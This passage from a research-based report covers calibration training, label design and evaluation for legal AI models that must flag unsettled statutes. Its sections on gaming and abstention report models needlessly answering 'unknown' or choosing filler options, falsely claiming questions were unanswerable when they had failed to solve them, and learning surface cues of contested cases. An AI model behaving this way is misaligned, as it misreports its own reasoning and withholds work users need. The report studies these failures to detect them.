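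Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model often had too little evidence. In a separate experiment, they trained it on maths. The table also shows how the HotpotQA models did on six datasets they were not trained on.

| Reward | HotpotQA: right / calibration error | Other datasets: right / calibration error | Maths: right / calibration error |
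|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 |
| Verdict only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

After training with the verdict-only reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. This would be expected if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer. The error was still lower than before training, but only because the model got more answers right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

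RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Telling the verdict-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is a concern for statutes, because a model trained on park by-laws may have to answer questions about tax. RLCR models also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A developer can check for this by asking the model how likely the ban is to cover the scooter and, separately, how likely it is not to. If the answers are 80% and 60%, at least one is wrong, because together they exceed 100%.

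### Two variants from 2026

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they trained models with RLCR themselves. Their method asks for two confidences, one in the answer and one in the reasoning behind it. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the gap between the two grows. If it is wrong, the model pays an extra penalty for having been confident in its reasoning. These are the results on maths:

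| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B: right / calibration error | Llama 8B: right / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 56.9% / 0.40 | 59.5% / 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% / 0.22 | 52.1% / 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% / 0.18 | 56.7% / 0.25 |

In maths, a wrong answer usually means the reasoning was faulty. But in contested law, a careful argument that three lawyers in ten would accept can lead to a "no" on the scooter. If the label is "yes", RL-ARC trains the model to treat that argument as faulty.

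The extra penalties also change which stated confidence earns the model the highest expected reward. Suppose a verdict has a 70% chance of matching the label, and the developer gives both extra penalties a weight of 1. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating about 58% confidence in its answer and 40% in its reasoning. Calibration might still improve in practice, because the models tested tended to be overconfident, but the guarantee behind RLCR no longer holds.

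In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a more detailed target, an estimated probability of error. To get it, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the meanings varied, and used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability. They then rewarded the model for stating a probability close to the target. The answers were fixed before this training began, so learning to state uncertainty couldn't make them worse.

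On the factual questions used for training, this method had a calibration error of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a Brier reward. On school maths problems, which the model had not trained on, its error was 3.15%, compared with 33.28% for the Brier reward. However, the Brier version was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the experiment used one model.

The target measures how much the model's own answers vary, which can differ greatly from how much lawyers disagree. For example, a method based on the spread of Claude 3.5's answers would treat most of the split court decisions as equally certain, because its answers on them rarely varied. The conversion into probabilities also uses a single correct answer per question, so with majority labels it would estimate the chance of disagreeing with the majority.

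### Why the label still matters

RLCR trains a model to report the probability that its answer matches the label. Whether that helps with contested law depends on how the developer produces the label. The table gives the expected reward for four answers to the scooter question, to which 70% of lawyers would say "yes".

| Answer | Label fixed as "yes" | Majority of a new panel of nine | One randomly drawn lawyer |
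|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 100% sure | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "Yes", 90% sure | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.45 |
| "Yes", 70% sure | 0.91 | 0.77 | **0.49** |
| "No", 30% sure | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.09 |

If the label is always "yes", a model earns the most reward by answering "yes" at 100% confidence, and it loses 0.09 if it reports the 70% split among lawyers instead. The calibration reward then reinforces false certainty. If a new panel of nine lawyers labels each similar case by majority vote, the best confidence is 90%, the chance that the majority says "yes". Of these three methods, only labeling each case with the verdict of one randomly drawn lawyer makes 70% the best confidence, for an expected reward of 0.7², or 0.49.

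The highest possible reward falls from 1 to 0.49 because nobody can predict which lawyer the program will draw. A developer who compares average rewards might therefore think the third model is worse, although only that model reports the division of opinion.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses a similar standard for testing. It measures overconfidence against a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. Ni and colleagues point out that with a fixed majority label, a model can be 100% confident on an item that splits people 60 to 40 and still have no calibration error.

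Grading against randomly drawn lawyers can still favor false certainty in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose 70% of lawyers would say "yes" in a case, and a group contains two answers, "yes" at 70% and "yes" at 100%. The program grades both against the same lawyer's verdict. The certain answer gets an advantage of +1 if that lawyer says "yes" and −1 if the lawyer says "no". Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favors it even though "yes" at 70% has the higher expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the Brier score's larger penalty for confident errors, which is what gives the 70% answer its higher expected reward.

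The developer can avoid this by grading each answer against all ten lawyers and averaging the results. "Yes" at 70% then earns 0.49 every time and "yes" at 100% earns 0.40, so the less certain answer scores higher. This requires no extra labeling if the developer has kept the individual votes, but no scoring rule can recover the split from the majority label alone.

### When graders mark down doubt

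Some rewards come from human preferences rather than from checking a verdict. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use the model's scores as the reward. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay with no new measurements, argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to an accurate, hedged one.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some right and wrong answers to questions of knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but all five scored the confident one higher. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

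The researchers partly corrected this without retraining the reward models. They compared each model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the component along that direction before calculating the score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%.

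It is unclear whether the correction would help with contested statutes. A reward model may treat a statement about the speaker's knowledge, such as "I'm not entirely sure", differently from a statement about the law, such as "no court has chosen between these readings". The desired ranking also depends on one answer being right, but on the toy car, an answer that sets out both readings should rank above either a confident "yes" or a confident "no". A developer could test this with pairs of answers that lawyers have ranked.

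People also treat hedges as signs of error. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept messages from an AI partner. When the researchers hedged every wrong message and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct messages didn't change significantly. When the AI chose where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedged messages were correct, and the hedges had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

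Rejecting a hedged message was sensible in that task because every message was either right or wrong. A rater who does the same with legal answers may mark down a true statement that the law is unsettled. Raters should therefore judge whether the doubt is justified, and they need to see the lawyers' votes or reasons to do so.

Some developers penalize hedging deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a set allowance, so five extra hedges cut it to about 61% of its original value. The penalty is meant to stop models from using vague wording to get better scores from an automated judge. Properly explaining the toy car case might take several phrases such as "could also mean", and the same rule would penalize them unless the developer exempted statements backed by a source.

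Doubt can also disappear when the graders disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a rule for training with two automated judges. If they differ strongly over an answer, the program replaces that answer's reward with the average reward of the group's other answers. This makes the answer's advantage zero, so an unreliable score doesn't affect the model. But if the judges differ because one reads "vehicle" widely and the other narrowly, the model learns nothing from their disagreement.

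## Combining the two labels and testing the trained model

A developer who stores each lawyer's answers can compute a majority label, a soft target and an unsettled label from the same record.

### A record for the scooter case

Suppose all ten lawyers have read the transport act, which treats light electric scooters as bicycles, and still vote seven to three that the by-law covers the scooter. The design of the record below is inferred from the weaknesses of each label on its own.

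| Field | Entry for the scooter |
|---|---|
| Facts | An adult rides an electric scooter through the park |
| Question | Does the by-law "No vehicles in the park" cover the scooter? |
| Jurisdiction | The town, under national transport law |
| Dates | Ride: 3 March 2026. Lawyers' answers: 1 May 2026 |
| Sources supplied | The by-law, its clause on parking fees, the transport act |
| Verdicts | 7 "yes", 3 "no" (vote share 0.70) |
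| Credences in "yes" | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 (average 0.60) |
| Does the law settle the case? | 4 "yes", 6 "no, the sources leave it open" |
| Unsettled mark | Yes |
| Reading that bans the scooter | A vehicle is anything self-propelled that carries a person (dictionaries) |
| Reading that allows it | A vehicle is motor traffic (the parking clause and the transport act) |
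| What would settle it | A binding ruling on "vehicle", or an amendment defining it |

Each lawyer also has a separate entry under a fixed code, such as "Lawyer 8: no; 0.30; the act's definition carries over to parks; the sources leave the question open".

The adjudicator reads the reasons before deciding whether to mark a case unsettled, so the vote alone doesn't determine that mark. A program can compute the other labels whenever the developer needs them.

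| Label | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The verdict of more than half the lawyers | Yes |
| Soft target from votes | Share voting "yes" | 0.70 |
| Soft target from credences | Average credence | 0.60 |
| Soft target from weighted votes | Each vote counts in proportion to the lawyer's confidence | 0.69 |
| Unsettled, strict threshold | A verdict needs eight votes | Unsettled |
| Unsettled, loose threshold | A verdict needs six votes | Yes |
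| Unsettled, adjudicated | The adjudicator's mark | Unsettled |

The closest precedent, *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024), is from outside law. It includes the raw ratings, their distribution, a probabilistic estimate that accounts for each annotator's competence, and a label that becomes "disagreement" if no answer has a 70% majority. Under that rule, seven "yes" votes out of ten are just enough for a "yes" label, and one changed vote would turn the scooter's label into "disagreement".

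*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes four levels of detail a dataset can offer: one label per item, the distribution of labels, each annotator's own labels, and those labels with information about the annotator's background. A developer who wants to correct for a panel with too many textualists needs the fourth. If the panel is only ten lawyers from one town, however, background details could identify them, so the developer may have to keep those details private.

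Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole record on statutory cases. Floro and colleagues collected one part of it in their French study by letting annotators attach a reason to a "no". Other projects avoid contested law. *OpenExempt* (2026), a benchmark about which assets a bankrupt person may keep, deliberately leaves out or rewrites provisions that call for subjective judgment. It can show whether a model hedges on settled cases, but not how the model handles contested ones.

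To test the record, a developer could compute majority labels, soft targets and unsettled labels from the same votes, then train one copy of a model on each and another on all three together. A larger panel would then label new cases on which to compare the copies. Until somebody does this, the main argument for the record is that it lets the developer choose later which labels to train on. Its main drawback is the time lawyers spend writing reasons.

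### Which label suits which tool

| Tool | Label | What the user sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must return a verdict | Majority label | "Yes" or "no" | The user can't see any doubt |
| Advises a lawyer | Soft target and unsettled mark | The division of opinion and both readings | The lawyer takes 70% for the chance of winning |
| Can refer cases to a person | Unsettled mark and an answer threshold | A verdict, or a referral with the reason for it | Staff get too many referrals |

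If a benefits office has to grant or refuse every claim, the developer can still train the model on vote shares and have the software return the verdict with a probability above 50%. In principle this gives the same verdicts as majority labels, and the office can log the close cases for later review.

A lawyer drafting an opinion can use the vote share to see how lopsided the dispute is and the mark to find the readings she has to answer.

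A tool that can refer cases may make fewer errors if staff can accept more needless referrals. Demir measured this trade-off in *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 study in which models had to identify what an earlier case decided or answer that none of the options fitted. Alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of the items. Demir then accepted its answer only if pplx-decider, a cheaper system that returns a probability for each option, chose the same one. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%. Needless reviews, in which a person checks an item although the correct holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

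In a thousand items, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more needless reviews. The check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review, which is surely true of a court filing. But the 12.7% understates the workload. About 31% of the items had no correct holding on the list, and Demir counts those as correct when the system cites nothing. Somebody would still have to find the missing authority in at least another fifth of the items.

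The best policy also depended on how bad a wrong citation was compared with a needless review. When Demir assumed it was ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of the real ratio, so a firm has to choose its own.

### An evaluation with 1,000 cases

Suppose a test set contains 800 settled and 200 contested cases. A model answers "unsettled" on 150 of the contested cases and 80 of the settled ones. Three figures describe how well it uses the label:

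- recall, the share of contested cases that it calls unsettled, is 150/200, or 75%;
- precision, the share of its "unsettled" answers that are correct, is 150/230, or 65%;
- the hedging rate, the share of settled cases that it calls unsettled, is 80/800, or 10%.

Suppose also that 650 of its 720 verdicts on settled cases are right. It then has 800 correct answers out of 1,000, an overall accuracy of 80%. Two very different models could have the same accuracy.

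| | This model | Never says "unsettled" | Very cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested cases called unsettled | 150 | 0 | 200 |
| Settled cases called unsettled | 80 | 0 | 150 |
| Right verdicts on settled cases | 650 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong verdicts on settled cases | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Recall | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | 65% | none | 57% |
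| Hedging rate | 10% | 0% | 19% |

The second model answers every settled case correctly but also gives a verdict on every contested one. The third recognizes every contested case but also withholds a verdict on nearly one settled case in five. A benefits office might prefer the second and a cautious law firm the third, but neither could choose between them using the accuracy figure.

Real systems with similar accuracy can also make different errors. In Demir's test with missing holdings, d1-ultra had an accuracy of 73.6% and pplx-decider 73.1%. When no option was correct, d1-ultra picked one 41.0% of the time and pplx-decider 56.5%. When the correct holding was on the list, d1-ultra wrongly answered "none" 9.5% of the time and pplx-decider 1.8%. Demir recommends publishing both error rates alongside accuracy.

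Precision depends on how common contested cases are. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases were contested, a model with the same recall and hedging rate would correctly call 75 cases unsettled and wrongly call 90 unsettled, so its precision would fall from 65% to 45%. Recall and the hedging rate are therefore better for comparing models across datasets, but users can judge how far to trust an "unsettled" answer from precision on a realistic mix of cases.

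The test also needs enough contested cases. With 200 of them, the 75% recall has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but with 20 the margin would be about 19 points.

The model gave verdicts on the other 50 contested cases, which is false certainty only if its stated confidence was high. The developer should record that confidence and the average distance between the model's probabilities and the lawyers' vote shares, separately for settled and contested cases. In a 1,000-item pilot, Demir asked the model GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. When it picked a holding although none was correct, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

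Finally, lawyers should check whether the model identified the actual dispute in each case it correctly labeled "unsettled". If it did so in only 120 of those 150 cases, it has properly explained 60% of the contested cases, not 75%.

### Tests that expose gaming

A model can do well on these measures by learning which cases *look* contested, such as any case about a toy car. Small changes to one case can reveal this, because the right answer changes while most of the words stay the same.

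| Version of the toy car case | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original | Unsettled |
| The battery is dead | No |
| The toy is red instead of blue | Unsettled |
| The by-law defines "vehicle" to include motorized toys | Yes |
| The by-law refers to a definition in section 2, which the prompt omits | A source is missing |
| A binding ruling holds that ride-on toys are vehicles | Yes |
| The prompt includes that ruling but asks how the law stood the day before | Unsettled |

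A model that always answers "unsettled" gets three of the seven right. The developer should therefore give credit only when the model answers both the original and the altered version correctly. A model that always answers "unsettled" then gets no credit for any pair whose correct answer changes.

#### Changing a fact or an authority

*PROSE* (2026) gives a method for changing one fact in a case. Its prompt has a language model rewrite a criminal case so that the guilty defendant is innocent, by altering a single element of the offence. The model must keep the other material facts as far as possible and replace any sentence that conflicts with the change. Without that last rule, the toy car's battery could be dead while the child still "drives along the path under power", which would make the new case contradictory instead of settled. *PROSE* doesn't produce pairs of contested and settled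 cases, so lawyers would have to confirm that the altered version is settled.

Changing the legal source shows whether the model uses it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) keeps the facts of a case fixed and asks about them under two different authorities, such as the human rights articles on private life and on torture. An unchanged answer isn't always a mistake, since two authorities can lead to the same verdict, so the clearest evidence comes from cases where the correct answers differ. For the toy car, a developer could switch between a definition that includes motorized toys and one that excludes them. If the model answers "yes" both times, it isn't applying the definition.

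A model can still recall a real authority after it is removed from the prompt. When Demir showed models only the citation of an earlier case, without the passage that discussed it, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If a developer withholds a famous ruling, the model might therefore answer correctly from memory, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the missing ruling. Developers can avoid this problem by using invented by-laws and rulings.

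#### Rewording or withdrawing the abstain option

Prompt wording alone can cause models to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

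The researchers then removed the option to abstain and asked the models again about the questions they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But if the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about a third of these questions, and many of the abstentions were reasonable.

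The models' explanations are more worrying for an "unsettled" label. When asked why they had abstained, the models said the question was objectively unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, even though they had simply failed to solve it. A legal tool with the same tendency would report that the law is unsettled when it just didn't know the answer. Ling and colleagues suggest that training causes this by rewarding both kinds of abstention in the same way, which is another reason to label them differently.

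The effect was small on questions with four substantive options, and it largely disappeared in the bigger of the Gemma models tested. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was correct, so they weren't picking it at random. None of the questions involved law, but asking whether a by-law covers a scooter has the same two-answer form as the questions that caused trouble.

A developer can run the same check by giving the model each settled case with no third option, and then with "unsettled", "open question" or an irrelevant word as the third option. If the model often picks the irrelevant word, it is using the third option to avoid giving a verdict. If it calls a case unsettled but reliably gives the right verdict when there is no third option, it is hedging. The developer can then raise the penalty for a false "unsettled" or add more settled cases to the training data. Asking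 the same question again is a weaker check, because the models repeated 66.1% of their needless abstentions in all three further attempts.

Legal material shows signs of the problem too. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models 236 United States Supreme Court opinions that overruled an earlier case and asked whether each opinion had overruled that case. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".

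| | True | False | Unknown | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 | 76% |

Gemini answered "unknown" to more than half of the questions, while GPT-5 wrongly denied nearly a quarter of the overrulings. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to name the overruled case, and Gemini did so correctly 173 times. Since it gave a verdict on only 105 questions when it could answer "unknown", it must have abstained on at least 68 overrulings that it identified in the other test. Newer models than these two from 2025 may do better, but both kinds of error are worth checking for when presenting a case before and after a ruling.

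#### Checking the source as well as the answer

A model can also keep the right answer but drop the part of its response that a lawyer could check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, each with a known answer and a governing statutory provision. The prompt asked for reasoning but not citations, though the models usually cited articles anyway.

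Liao then added one sentence allowing the models to leave out an article number if they were unsure of it. These are the results on the civil-law questions:

| | Gemma | LLaMA | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited an article, original prompt | 70.7% | 79.5% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Cited an article, with the added sentence | 5.3% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly, original prompt | 71.3% | 42.5% | 37.1% | 74.7% |
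| Answered correctly, with the added sentence | 71.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 72.4% |

An evaluation that measured only correct answers would have missed the change in Gemma. Losing the citations wasn't necessarily bad, because only about 15% of Gemma's responses with a citation had included the governing article. But in 85.7% of their responses without an article number, the three models that almost stopped citing articles still referred to the law in terms too vague for a reader to check, such as "under the Civil Code".

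Liao therefore proposes scoring the answer and the authority together. On the criminal-law questions, 24.0% to 42.4% of responses had the right answer without the governing provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% had the provision but the wrong answer. For contested cases, the same scheme would distinguish a correct "unsettled" that cites real support for each reading from one that cites nothing or irrelevant sources. The scoring would have to accept several authorities, since a contested case has at least two readings. Liao's strict matching may count some relevant provisions as misses, and multiple-choice questions let a model find the answer by elimination, so the gap between correct answers and correct authority could be smaller in open-ended work.

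### Relabeling after a ruling or an amendment

Even a carefully tested label can go out of date when the law changes. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they examined grades a model on which version of the law it used.

Their own benchmark dates each question and stores both the text in force at the time of the decision and the current text. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force didn't list siblings. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads the current text gets that case wrong.

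Not every amendment requires a new label. When thirteen models were given the current text, their scores fell by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 on questions where the amendment had changed the rule, but did not fall where it had changed only the wording. For example, Thai law now divides marital property between "each spouse" instead of "the man and the woman", but a couple's land is still split equally. By contrast, a change to one cross-reference in the Bankruptcy Act removed a protection for some buyers. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to whether a label needs to change, and a lawyer has to read each amendment against the affected cases.

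A court ruling doesn't change a statute's text, so tracking versions of the statute won't reveal it. The developer has to search the records' entries on what would settle each point. A lawyer then checks whether the ruling binds courts in the relevant jurisdiction, whether a higher court may still reverse it, and whether it decides this dispute or a narrower one.

A court usually explains what a statute already meant, so its ruling generally applies to earlier events too, while an amendment usually applies only to later ones. Suppose the woman rode her scooter in March. If a binding ruling in June holds that scooters are vehicles, her case is settled when a lawyer looks at it in July. If the council instead adds scooters to the by-law in June, her ride in March still falls under the old wording and remains unsettled. The record therefore needs both the date of the events and the date of the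 lawyers' answers. Criminal law and some statutes make exceptions, which the panel should note.

The developer should relabel affected cases as soon as an amendment takes effect or a ruling becomes binding. It should also review the remaining unsettled cases at regular intervals in case the search missed a change. Three lawyers can first check whether the change settles the case. If they disagree, the developer should reconvene the full panel.

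If the model trains on both the old record and the new one, each prompt has to include its date. Without dates, the model would see identical scooter cases with soft targets of 0.70 and 1.00. If the two targets appeared equally often, it would learn to predict 0.85, which is wrong for both periods.

After retraining, the developer needs to check that the model has stopped applying the old law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 contract cases. The systems got 80% to 100% right on established topics such as offer and acceptance, but only 50% to 70% on the ten cases about India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 and related developments. Their errors on those ten cases tended to repeat the earlier law. Ten cases are too few to rank the systems, because each answer changes a score by ten percentage points. A larger test could borrow from LawShift,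 a benchmark that covers 31 types of statutory change, according to *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).
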